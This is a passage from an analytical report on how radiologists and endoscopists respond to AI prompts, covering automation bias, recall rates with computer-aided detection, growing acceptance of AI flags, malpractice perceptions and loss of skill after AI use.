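The evidence is mixed on whether trainees are the most likely to be harmed by AI prompts. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten residents with 3 to 12 months of breast imaging experience each assessed 223 breasts. Four weeks later they reviewed their assessments with AI output, and they changed the BI-RADS category, their confidence or both in 541 of the 2,230 pairs of readings.

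Residents gave "trust in AI over initial judgment" as their reason for 341 of the 541 changes (63%). Taken alone, this figure overstates their deference to the AI, because 271 of the 341 changes affected only their confidence. They gave this reason for 70 of the 216 changes of category (32%).

Residents' exact agreement with two experts rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the categories they changed, 131 moved closer to the experts' verdict and 80 moved further away. But the share of readings in which residents gave one of the two highest confidence ratings rose from 70% to 81%.

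Exact agreement understates the benefit, though. At the level of suspicion that normally leads to a biopsy, the residents identified 82% of the cases that the experts considered suspicious, up from 72%, and cleared the others as often as before. The results therefore do not point to overall harm, although 80 changes were in the wrong direction. The experts' opinion was the only standard, so nobody knows how many of the changes concerned an actual cancer. Some of the changes might also have come from the second look alone, because no group reviewed its assessments without AI.

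### When reader and AI disagreed in Singapore

In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025), 17 radiologists at a Singapore hospital read 500 mammograms, half from women with cancer. They first read without AI and, after a month's break, read the same images with a program called FxMammo. The table shows the number of readings in which the radiologist and the program disagreed.

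| Outcome | 4 consultants | 4 senior residents | 9 junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI found a cancer, reader missed it | 157 | 215 | 502 |
| AI cleared a healthy woman, reader did not | 17 | 23 | 58 |
| Reader found a cancer, AI missed it | 66 | 60 | 97 |
| Reader cleared a healthy woman, AI did not | 79 | 82 | 181 |
| All disagreements | 319 | 380 | 838 |
| Share in which the AI was right | 55% | 63% | 67% |

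The counts fit the sensitivities Goh and colleagues report for reading with AI, but not those for reading without it. They also imply that the program missed 51 of the 250 cancers. By these counts, consultants reading with AI found 32% of the cancers the program had missed and 80% of those it had found. Senior residents found 29% and 73%, and junior residents 21% and 72%.

The low figures for the AI's misses resemble the Nottingham result, but they do not establish that the AI caused harm. Cancers that software misses are often hard for people to find too, and the counts do not show how many of these 51 cancers the radiologists would have found without the AI.

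The other disagreements look more like readers ignoring the AI than relying on it too much. Readers failed 874 times, about a quarter of their opportunities, to report a cancer that the program had found, and they rejected 87% of its false positives. However, Goh and colleagues let readers consider several thresholds, so a result counted as positive in the analysis may not have looked like a firm warning.

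Residents' overall sensitivity rose with AI, from 56.9% to 61.6% for juniors and from 55.4% to 64.1% for seniors. If the AI caused these increases, its help with the cancers it found must have outweighed any harm on the 20% it missed. But everyone used the AI in the second session, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

Rejecting AI output is sensible when the software is poor. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports 86 instances in which most of the radiologists disagreed with a program for detecting fractures in children with brittle bones. The radiologists were right in 76 of them.

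Radiologists who use AI in routine work also say they are hard to persuade. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only 2 of 65 radiologists said they trusted a tool for detecting bleeding in the skull when it conflicted with their first impression, while 33 trusted it when it agreed. These answers do not rule out over-reliance, because a radiologist who has overlooked a bleed will see no conflict when the tool flags nothing and will be reassured.

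### What a decisive study would measure

The Nottingham experiment provides the strongest evidence of harm, because the same readers judged the same cancers with and without AI. The rise in sensitivity in MASAI is evidence against overall harm, but it does not show how readers treated the cancers that the software missed.

A trial that randomized only whether readers see the prompts could test whether the harm carries over to the clinic. Researchers would also need to run the software on the mammograms in the group without prompts. They could then identify the cancers the AI missed in both groups, including those diagnosed after a negative screen, and compare how many the readers caught.

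A rough calculation shows that such a trial would have to be large. If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer and the software misses a tenth of these cancers, it will miss only six among 10,000 women. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 71% to 39%, the trial would need about 34 cancers missed by the software in each group, or some 57,000 women per group, slightly more than MASAI had. To detect a fall from 71% to 61%, it would need about 580,000 women per group, and more if some readers are much better than others.

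A cheaper option would be to adapt the method of *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* and add old mammograms with known outcomes, including some AI misses, to ordinary worklists. Some readers would see each added case with AI output and others without it. Cancer would remain rare, readers would treat every case as a real patient, and staff would intercept any recalls from the added cases. The added cases would have to be few enough that readers did not notice the AI making more errors than usual.

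Either study should record whether the reader recalls the woman as well as how the reader classifies the image, since the two can differ, as they did in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. In programmes with double reading, researchers should also record the second reader's decision and the final result after consensus, since one reader's mistake harms the woman only if nobody corrects it.

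## Whether prompts raise recall rates

Nearly every woman who comes for breast screening is healthy, so the effect of AI prompts on the recall rate depends mostly on what readers do with false ones:

Extra recalls = healthy women with a prompt × share of them recalled only because of it

Suppose the software places prompts on the images of roughly 1,000 healthy women for every 10,000 women screened. If readers recall 2% of those 1,000 women because of the prompts, they add 20 recalls, and the recall rate rises by 0.2 percentage points. The table gives the extra recalls per 10,000 women for other values.

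| Healthy women prompted | Readers act on 1% | Readers act on 2% | Readers act on 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| 6,400 | 64 | 128 | 320 |

The last row is realistic for older software. The program that Gilbert and colleagues studied put at least one mark on 64% of normal examinations. Readers who dismissed 95% of the prompts would still have raised the recall rate by 3.2 percentage points.

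The formula leaves out the recalls that software prevents when the absence of marks reassures a reader who was unsure about a healthy woman.

In an Italian experiment reported in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues (2003) asked 19 radiologists to read 120 mammograms, first alone and then with CAD marks. The program marked 82% of the healthy women, and the share of healthy women recalled rose from 16.9% to 23.9%. But the researchers kept every recall a radiologist had made when reading alone, even if the radiologist dropped it after seeing the CAD marks. The radiologists did drop many of their suspicions. On cancers the program had not marked, they reported a suspicion in 77 of 304 readings without CAD and in only 31 with it. If they dropped suspicions about healthy women too, the real rise in recalls was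 smaller than seven percentage points.

### Older computer-aided detection in practice

The first large study of CAD in ordinary American practice followed 43 mammography facilities in three states from 1998 to 2002. Seven adopted CAD, all using R2 ImageChecker, the program used in the early British experiments. Their recall rate then rose from 10.1% to 13.2%, and biopsies rose from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms, but the number of cancers found hardly changed.

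The seven facilities had chosen to adopt CAD, so they may have differed from the 36 that never used it. Before adoption they recalled fewer women (10.1% against 11.2%), so some rise towards the average would not have been surprising. However, their recall rate rose well past the average, although their patients and radiologists stayed much the same. Leaving out each facility's first three months with CAD made little difference, so brief unfamiliarity with the software does not explain the rise.

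The researchers estimated that CAD led to about 157 extra recalls for each additional cancer found. This estimate may be too favourable to CAD, because it depends on a rise in sensitivity that could be due to chance, given that only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer. Dividing the extra recalls by the raw change in the detection rate gives about 620 extra recalls per additional cancer.

The British trial CADET II tested whether one reader with computer-aided detection (CAD) could replace two readers without it. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports on 31,057 women at three English centres. For 28 in every 30 women, the mammograms were read both ways, which allowed a close comparison. Double reading found 199 of 227 cancers, and single reading with CAD found 198. Single reading with CAD led to the recall of 3.9% of women, compared with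 3.4% for double reading, a difference of roughly 145 recalls.

Like MASAI, CADET II changed both the number of readers and the information they saw, so the extra half point in the recall rate could come from false prompts or from the absence of a second reader to argue against a doubtful recall. A health service may have more reason to consider the cost of CAD than the cause of the extra recalls. According to Masud and colleagues, an economic analysis of the trial found that replacing the second reader with CAD would cost £227 to £590 more per 1,000 women, depending on the size of the screening unit. The saving in reading time did not cover the equipment, training and additional assessments.

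By the time of the largest American study, most screening mammograms in the country went through CAD. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it between 2003 and 2009. They found no rise in recalls and no gain in cancers. The table sets their adjusted results beside those of the two earlier studies. The CADET II detection rates come from *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?*

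| Measure | Seven US facilities, before and after CAD | CADET II, double reading and single reading with CAD | Lehman and colleagues, without and with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | 10.1%, 13.2% | 3.4%, 3.9% | 9.1%, 8.7% |
| Specificity | 90.2%, 87.2% | 97.4%, 96.9% | 91.4%, 91.6% |
| Sensitivity | 80.4%, 84.0% | 87.7%, 87.2% | 87.3%, 85.3% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.15, 4.20 | 7.06, 7.02 | 4.1, 4.1 |

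The recall figures in the last column are a model's estimates for a typical radiologist. The raw counts differ in the opposite direction, with radiologists recalling 10.3% of women when they used CAD and 9.0% when they did not. A few busy radiologists with high recall rates could produce this difference if they happened to work with CAD. Comparing the same radiologists with and without CAD is a better test, and Lehman and colleagues could do this for the 107 who read both ways. Their odds of correctly clearing a healthy woman were almost the same with CAD (odds ratio 1.02, interval 0.99 to 1.05), but their sensitivity was lower, at 83.3% compared with 89.6%. The researchers advise caution because this is a subgroup result, but it is consistent with radiologists relying too much on the absence of a prompt.

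A much smaller comparison also found little difference in recall rates. Ridley's *How will AI impact image interpretation process?* describes four Wisconsin radiologists who worked at one site with CAD and another without. They recalled 545 of 4,874 women (11.2%) with CAD and 876 of 7,946 (11.0%) without it. A comparison of this size could easily have missed a true rise of one percentage point. The radiologist who had read the fewest cases with CAD had the highest recall rate when using it.

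It is unclear why recalls rose at the seven facilities but not in the later study. By the later study, digital images had replaced film, the software had changed, and radiologists had had years to get used to it. Lehman and colleagues got the same results when they excluded each radiologist's first year of CAD use, which is some evidence against practice as the explanation. The evidence as a whole does not rule out that the older software raised recalls. A 2008 meta-analysis of ten studies, which Lehman and colleagues cite, found that CAD significantly increased recalls without significantly improving detection.

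### Larger prompts and the decision to recall

Totals like these do not show whether readers recalled the women the software had marked. Gilbert and colleagues examined this directly, using the decisions of eight British readers who reread 10,096 mammograms from 1996 with CAD. They analysed the decisions on 315 women with cancer and 861 healthy women. Most of the cancers were found only after the 1996 screen, so many would have been hard or impossible to see.

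Readers recalled 40 of the 555 healthy women with a prompt (7%) and 5 of the 306 without one (2%). They recalled 82% of the women who had a prompt on the cancer itself and 15% of the other women with cancer.

Larger symbols, which stood for a higher estimated chance of malignancy, generally went with more recalls.

| Largest prompt | Healthy women recalled | Women with cancer recalled |
|---|---|---|
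| Small mass prompt | 14 of 275 (5%) | 17 of 24 (71%) |
| Large mass prompt | 19 of 197 (10%) | 49 of 52 (94%) |
| Small calcification prompt | 2 of 72 (3%) | 11 of 14 (79%) |
| Large calcification prompt | 5 of 11 (45%) | 13 of 19 (68%) |

The table shows only an association between prompt size and recall, so it can't measure how much a large prompt affects the reader's decision. Software and readers respond to many of the same features. A dense, irregular patch gets a large prompt, but it would also worry a radiologist who saw no prompt. The readers had written down their own findings before opening the prompts, so they had surely already decided on some of the 40 recalls.

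If prompts caused the whole difference between the 7% and 2% recall rates, they were responsible for about 31 of the 45 recalls of healthy women, or 3.6 percentage points of the recall rate. This is a rough upper limit, and the true effect could be as low as zero. Readers still dismissed the prompts on 93% of the healthy women who had them. They had practised doing so for two months on training sets in which cancer became steadily rarer.

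### The software's own recall rate

Reports on AI in screening often give the share of examinations that the software alone would recall. That share can be several times the recall rate of readers who use the software.

A breast screening unit in Derby and Burton, England, ran an AI program on 9,547 examinations between December 2023 and March 2024 without letting the results affect the women's care. AuntMinnieEurope reports that the AI would have recalled 13.6% of the women, while the unit's double readers recalled 3.2% after consensus discussion. Because the AI's recalls were counted without such a discussion, a somewhat fairer comparison is with the unit's human recall rate before consensus, which is usually between 5% and 5.5%. The AI's rate was still about two and a half times as high.

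Radiologists then reviewed the 1,135 examinations that only the AI had flagged and recalled one woman, whose further tests were normal. In the formula's terms, the software issued prompts for nearly 1,200 women per 10,000, readers acted on about 0.1% of the prompts, and the recall rate rose by 0.01 percentage points. Only follow-up can show whether the radiologists were right to dismiss the other prompts.

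Dismissing so many flags takes time. The unit would have had to hold about 119 extra reviews per 1,000 women to recall one woman in the whole period. The software also missed 8 of the 91 cancers that the unit found. Shama Puri and the other radiologists who ran the evaluation concluded that the program was not safe in practice. They feared that the extra reviews might lead to unnecessary recalls.

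Health Imaging's *AI 'not safe' to be implemented as a solo reader* says the recall rate was high because the software had not learned to use earlier mammograms as radiologists do. Other programs flag far fewer women. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, which tested Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms, gives a specificity of 94.3% for the AI and 95.2% for the first human reader. How often a program flags women also depends on its threshold and the mammography equipment. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* found that the rate can triple after an equipment upgrade.

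### Why recalls stayed level in Europe

Recall rates with AI were close to those of the control groups in MASAI (2.1% against 1.9%) and, after adjustment, in PRAIM (3.7% against 3.8%). This is partly because readers see fewer false prompts, so wrongly acting on a few percent of them adds few recalls. Google's system would flag about 6% of healthy women, whereas the program in the study by Gilbert and colleagues marked 64% and the one in Florence 82%.

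European programmes also review flagged examinations again before recalling patients. The next table uses figures from three programmes in which software flagged examinations that at least one radiologist had already cleared. In PRAIM the same radiologist looked again, in ScreenTrustCAD a consensus panel decided whether to recall the patient, and in Hungary an additional reader decided.

| Programme | Flags per 10,000 women | Share that led to recall | Extra recalls per 10,000 women | Recalls per cancer found |
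|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | 86 | 24% | 21 | 2.7 |
| ScreenTrustCAD | 343 | 4.6% | 16 | 4.5 |
| Hungary | 882 | 3.2% | 28 | 2.9 |

The Hungarian software raised ten times as many flags as the German safety net, but the extra recalls differed by less than a factor of two. Radiologists dismissed a larger share of flags where flags were more common. In all three programmes, the extra recalls added about 0.2 percentage points to the recall rate, as in the worked example, though the PRAIM figure may include women whom the other radiologist would have recalled anyway.

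Arbitration can have a similar effect when AI replaces a reader. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* compared AI and human second readers in 45,602 cases from two British centres. After arbitration, the recall rate was 0.3 points lower with AI, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Guidance in Sweden and the rest of Europe recommends recalling no more than 5% of women, according to *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*. Radiologists who work under such a limit are used to dismissing doubtful findings, and they probably treat doubtful prompts the same way. This habit may limit extra recalls, but any given number of them is a larger proportional increase when the starting rate is low. Twenty extra recalls per 10,000 women would be a 10% increase for a clinic that recalls 2%, but less than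 a 2% increase for one that recalls 11%.

### Single reading in the United States

American radiologists usually work without a second reader or a consensus panel, and they recall many more women than European radiologists do. The American College of Radiology recommends a recall rate of no more than 12%, and AuntMinnie's *DBT has lower recall rate in large U.S. study* reports that in some surveys fewer than two-thirds of radiologists met that standard. The European results therefore may not apply in the United States, where AI prompts could lead to more recalls or fewer than those results suggest. If an American radiologist acts on a false prompt, the woman is usually recalled without further review. But a radiologist who recalls one woman in ten is recalling many healthy women, and a reassuring AI result might prevent those recalls.

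In the most relevant recent study, described by AuntMinnie, Ambinder and colleagues found that neither the recall rate nor the cancer detection rate changed significantly after radiologists began using the AI tool Transpara. They compared 24,520 women screened with the tool in 2024 and 2025 with 21,630 screened before its introduction, in 2022 and 2023. All had tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces images of thin slices of the breast, and one radiologist read each examination.

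This result is reassuring about large rises in recall but not small ones. If the clinics recalled about 10% of women, a study this large would have a good chance of detecting a rise of 0.8 percentage points, so it would have caught a jump like the one at the seven CAD facilities but not the 0.2-point rise seen in Europe. With about five cancers per 1,000 women, it could also easily have missed a worthwhile benefit, even one as large as MASAI's 1.4 extra cancers detected per 1,000.

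*Large Mammography Study Shows AI-Aided DBT Bolsters Cancer Detection* (Hall, 2026) reports a more favourable result from over 100,000 tomosynthesis examinations, in which AI support helped detect more cancers without raising the recall rate. The study was retrospective, so it is weaker evidence than a trial of how radiologists would use the same software in daily work.

Another problem with American before-and-after studies is that radiologists were usually already using prompts in the "before" period. A survey cited by Masud and colleagues found that 92% of digital mammography practices had older CAD in 2016. In ASSURE, a large American study of an AI workflow called DeepHealth, radiologists had the output of older CAD both before and after the AI was introduced. The ASCO Post's *Large AI Breast Cancer Screening Trial Increases Detection Rate by 20%* reports a 21.6% increase in cancers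 found. If the older marks had already been inflating recalls, adding better software could leave the recall rate unchanged or lower it, and the result would be weak evidence of what prompts would do at a clinic that had never used them.

A randomized trial would help with most of these difficulties. Topol mentions one under way in the United States, PRISM, which involves 400,000 women and uses Transpara. If half the women were in each group and radiologists recalled 10% of them, the trial could detect a change in the recall rate of less than 0.3 percentage points.

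### When a higher recall rate is worth having

A low recall rate does not by itself show good performance, since a clinic that recalled nobody would have a rate of zero. In the laboratory study *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five radiologists' sensitivity fell significantly when they had to reduce their recalls to 15% and then 10% of cases.

The relevant measure is the number of extra recalls needed to find one extra cancer. A second human reader is a useful benchmark. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the first radiologist recalled 2,928 of 99,013 women and found 616 cancers. The second recalled another 612 women and found another 82 cancers, or one for every 7.5 extra recalls. European programmes have long accepted that ratio. The AI flags in Germany, Sweden and Hungary led to fewer than five extra recalls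 per extra cancer, while the old CAD program in the United States led to 157 or more.

The overall positive predictive value can obscure a lower value among the added recalls. When the second reader joined, the overall value fell only from 21.0% to 19.7%, but the value for women whom only the second reader recalled was 13.4%. A hospital that wants to know whether its prompts are worthwhile should therefore calculate the value for the added recalls separately.

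The type of cancer found through the extra recalls also matters because of overdiagnosis. At the seven American facilities, detection of in situ cancers rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 after they adopted CAD, while detection of invasive cancers fell from 2.98 to 2.63, though chance could explain either change. Lehman and colleagues also found more in situ cancers among women screened with CAD (1.2 versus 0.9 per 1,000), but no more invasive ones.

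Suppose AI prompts lead to 100 extra recalls among 10,000 women and find ten more cancers. Ninety women have had needless tests, or nine for every extra cancer found. If four of the ten cancers would never have caused harm, there are 15 needless recalls for each cancer that would have, and four women may also have had surgery or radiotherapy they did not need. Unnecessary treatment of those four women would probably matter more than the 90 false alarms.

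A woman's chance of having had at least one false alarm grows with each screen. AuntMinnie's *DBT leads to fewer false-positive results than mammography* cites an American estimate that 61% of women screened every year for ten years would have at least one false-positive recall, and 7% to 9% would have a false-positive biopsy recommendation. If screens were independent, a 9% chance of recall at each one would produce that 61%. Raising the chance to 9.2% would bring the ten-year figure to 62%, a difference few women would notice. Raising it to 12%, about the increase seen after the seven facilities adopted CAD, would bring the ten-year figure to 72%.

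Whether such a rise is acceptable depends on how many false alarms people would accept for each cancer found earlier, which cannot be determined from statistics. But counts of interval cancers and of advanced cancers at the next screen can show whether finding cancers earlier helped. If neither count falls, the women recalled because of the prompts went through the tests and worry for little or no benefit.

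## Whether growing agreement with AI is learning or complacency

Most reading experiments last only a few sessions, and MASAI and PRAIM each enrolled women for less than two years. Readers who use a program for longer may come to agree with it more often, either because they have learned that it is usually right or because they have stopped checking it carefully.

### Five years of scans for lung clots

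A large American hospital system provides the most detailed record of such a change. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 of its CT scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. The scans date from 2012 to 2024, and 389 radiologists signed the reports. Eight sites introduced the same AI program at different times between August 2019 and July 2022.

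When the program detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displays an orange alert, with a preview of the suspicious image and a heat map. Other scans keep their place and get a grey marker. In practice, radiologists had nearly always opened the scan before the alert arrived, so the program mostly acted as a check on a reading they had already started.

In the first year, radiologists rejected about 30% of the program's positive flags. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. Throughout the period, radiologists diagnosed a clot in 2% to 3% of the cases where the program found none.

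The table shows the results per 1,000 scans, from the 53,880 for which both an AI result and a radiologist's diagnosis were available.

| | Radiologist diagnosed a clot | Radiologist did not |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged a clot | 89 | 17 |
| AI did not flag a clot | 16 | 878 |

Averaged across radiologists, agreement with the program was 97% for negative results and 84% for positive ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily, but radiologists overruled the program about equally often in each direction. They rejected 17 of its 106 flags and made 16 extra diagnoses among its 894 negative results, so the percentages differ mainly because there were far fewer flags. Two radiologists reading the same scans independently would show a similar gap, because most patients have no clot.

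### Differences between radiologists

Radiologists differed widely in how often they rejected flags. At the 95th percentile, the rejection rate was about 65% in the year the AI arrived, 30% by year two and about 50% by year five. The median rate fell from about 20% to zero. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the rebound at the 95th percentile may reflect too much deference at first and more independent judgement later.

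The small number of flags each radiologist saw could produce much of this pattern. A radiologist with the median workload read 5.4 of these scans a month, or about seven flags a year. If every radiologist had the same 12% chance of rejecting any flag, about four in ten of those who saw seven flags would reject none, and about one in five of those who saw only two would reject exactly one, a rejection rate of 50%. The percentiles also don't follow individuals, since different radiologists can be at the top each year. The rebound is therefore weak evidence that anyone regained their independence.

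The program also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the AI's key image before signing a report. The table divides 153 radiologists into four groups by this measure of engagement.

| Average share of alerts viewed this way | Share of flags accepted |
|---|---|
| 8% | 81% |
| 18% | 88% |
| 26% | 91% |
| 45% | 81% |

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues propose that the least engaged radiologists bypassed the AI, while the most engaged examined its evidence and found reasons to reject it. But frequent doubts could also lead to frequent viewing, since a radiologist who cannot see a clot has more reason to open the preview. Each group had only about 38 radiologists, and those who had seen very few flags counted as much as those who had seen hundreds.

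Women accepted 88% of flags and men 82% (p = 0.037), while experience made no clear difference. With so many characteristics compared, one p-value that low could easily arise by chance.

### What could explain the fall in rejections

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say the fall could reflect learning or automation bias, and mention liability as another possible motive. The hospitals also changed in other ways. The vendor integrated the alerts more closely with the reading software, and 187 radiologists read scans after the AI arrived, compared with 309 before. These explanations lead to different predictions about false flags.

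| Explanation | Why radiologists reject fewer flags | Share of false flags accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Justified learning | They discover that many flags they doubted were right | Does not rise |
| Complacency | They check flags less carefully | Rises |
| Fear of liability | They still have doubts but avoid overruling the AI | Rises |
| Changed interface | They notice the flag and its evidence more often | Could rise or fall |
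| Changed staff | Those who rejected many flags leave or read fewer scans | Could rise or fall, though no individual changes |

A new version of the program that raised fewer false flags would also lower the rejection rate, even if radiologists behaved exactly as before.

Agreement rates can distinguish learning from complacency only if it is known which AI flags were correct. The next table uses 1,000 flags in each year and assumes that radiologists made the fewest errors possible given their rejection rate.

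| | If 88% of flags are right | If 70% of flags are right |
|---|---|---|
| First year, 300 rejected | 180 real clots rejected | No errors |
| Second year, 120 rejected | No errors | 180 false flags accepted |

The hospital's records of agreement would look the same whether radiologists had learned to stop dismissing real clots or had stopped catching the program's mistakes. The first change would save lives, since more than 30% of patients with an untreated pulmonary embolism die, compared with fewer than 10% of those treated. With the second, 180 patients may take blood thinners they do not need.

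Specialists could settle the question with fairly little work by rereading 100 scans whose AI flags radiologists accepted in the second year, without seeing the AI output or the original report. They would find about 20 false flags in the second case and none in the first. They would also need to reread some scans with rejected flags and some from the first year, because the truth probably lies between these extremes.

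### What the diagnoses and deaths reveal

If the program flags 10.7% of scans and radiologists accept another 18 of every 100 flags, the share of scans with a diagnosed clot should rise by about 1.9 percentage points. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found no such rise. Radiologists diagnosed clots in 10.1% of scans before they had the AI and 10.3% afterwards, and the monthly rate fluctuated between 7% and 14% without a visible shift.

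One possible reason is that the program flagged fewer scans over time. Radiologists diagnose flagged clots in about 9.4% of all scans whether they accept 70% of flags when the program flags 13.4% of scans or 88% when it flags 10.7%. A change in the patients could also have hidden a rise, since the share of scans from emergency departments grew from 56% to 75% and the pandemic began within months of the first installations.

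Death rates also do not show whether the growing agreement was learning or complacency. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged, and the one-year rate was 11.7% before the AI and 11.8% after. But deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1%, a difference more than five times its standard error and so unlikely to be due to chance. The pandemic and the larger share of emergency patients could account for the rise, and nothing in the data links it to the AI. About nine in ten of the patients had no diagnosed clot, so even a large change in how radiologists handled flags would have little effect on deaths in the whole group.

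Some patients had a second scan within 30 days, which offers a partial check on AI flags that radiologists had rejected. The published percentages correspond to 26 patients whose first flag was rejected. On the second scan, the radiologist and the AI agreed that 17 had no clot and 8 had one. In the remaining patient, only the radiologist diagnosed a clot. Some of these nine clots may have been present at the first scan, and others may have formed later.

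Radiologists learn much less from second scans about the false flags they accepted. A patient diagnosed with a clot usually receives blood thinners, and if the next scan is clear, doctors will naturally assume the treatment worked. A patient who was wrongly diagnosed would have the same record. Radiologists may therefore get regular feedback that seems to confirm the flags they accepted, even when those flags were wrong.

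Readers consistently disagreed with 2% to 3% of the AI's negative results. This is some evidence against general complacency, because readers who had stopped searching would find fewer of the clots that the AI had missed. But the rate was so low that a drop of one fifth would change it by only about half a percentage point.

*Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports* describes a smaller experiment in which the same five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays in seven batches, starting from draft reports written by AI. The share of drafts they found acceptable rose from 54.6% to 60.2%, while reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds. Staff turnover cannot explain these changes, but practice and less careful checking both could.

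Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the lung-clot data to estimate the AI's effect on diagnostic skill and patients' health, drawing on the AI's staggered introduction and the nearly random assignment of patients to radiologists. Following the same radiologists from year to year would also show how much of the fall in rejections came from turnover.

### Whether fear of lawsuits could play a part

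A radiologist who rejects an AI flag leaves a record of having dismissed it. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes an experiment by Grayson Baird of Brown University and colleagues on how jurors might view such a record. Members of the public read about a malpractice case and decided whether the radiologist was liable. The radiologist had missed either a brain abnormality in a stroke patient or a chest abnormality in a patient who later died, according to Medicine@Brown (2025). The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about the AI.

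Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain case.

| What participants learned | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Participants judged the radiologist considerably more harshly for overruling a correct flag than for missing the same bleed when the software missed it too. Telling them the AI's error rates reduced this difference, presumably because they could then see why a radiologist might reject a flag.

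The radiologist's workflow also affected how people judged a missed bleed. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that participants were almost 50% more likely to side against a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it.

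Jurors may also be lenient towards doctors who follow AI advice. Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* describes an experiment outside imaging in which participants judged a physician's choice of chemotherapy dose. They viewed the physician more favourably for accepting the AI's advice, particularly when the advice was to give standard care, even if the decision turned out to be wrong and harmed the patient.

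Together, these results suggest that a radiologist worried about lawsuits has a reason to accept doubtful flags. They also fit the lung-clot study, where radiologists came to reject fewer positive flags but overruled negative results as often as before. When the AI misses a clot that a radiologist can see, the radiologist has no similar legal reason to ignore the clot.

This evidence is still indirect. The participants were laypeople reading summaries, and the experiments measured their verdicts, not what radiologists do. The imaging cases involved only missed findings, so they do not show how jurors would treat a radiologist who accepted a false flag and caused a patient to bleed from needless treatment. Also, the threat of a lawsuit existed from the day the AI arrived, so it can explain a two-year fall in rejections only if radiologists gradually became more aware of it.

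### Reading without AI after years of using it

If radiologists search less carefully because software is helping them, they may do worse without it. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance*, tested this with three senior radiologists who had used AI for about 26 months to find lung nodules (small round spots that are occasionally cancer). The radiologists stopped using AI and reread 980 chest CT scans they had reported before they started using it. After three months without AI, they read the scans again.

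| Reading | Scans with at least one reported nodule |
|---|---|
| Original report, before AI | 370 (37.8%) |
| Just after stopping AI | 260 (26.5%) |
| After three months without AI | 423 (43.2%) |

The drop and recovery look like a temporary dependence on the software, and nodules of 5 mm or less accounted for most of the change. But the original reports came from clinical work, whereas the radiologists reread the scans for research and from the images alone. They may have been less thorough when no patient depended on the result. Less thorough reading would not explain the recovery, since both rereadings were done under the same conditions. However, by the second rereading the radiologists were seeing the scans for the third time.

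Wu and colleagues had no independent diagnosis, so they measured how often radiologists reported nodules but not whether those reports were correct. Some of the nodules missing from the second reading may have been false alarms or too small to be worth reporting. The study also lacked a comparison group of radiologists who had never used AI.

The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI marks possible growths on the live video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The system switched on or off automatically according to the date, so doctors could not choose which patients to examine with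 it.

| Period | Colonoscopies | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patient's age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it.

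Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres gave the free places to people on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the heavier workload might have caused the decline.

The figures for days with AI strengthen this doubt. In a meta-analysis that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised detection by about eight points, yet the Polish doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients when using AI than they had before it was introduced. Chance could explain this, as could tiredness or a different mix of patients, either of which would lower detection on days with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that, if using AI weakens doctors' unaided performance, the control groups in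 earlier trials may have done worse than usual, making AI look more useful than it was.

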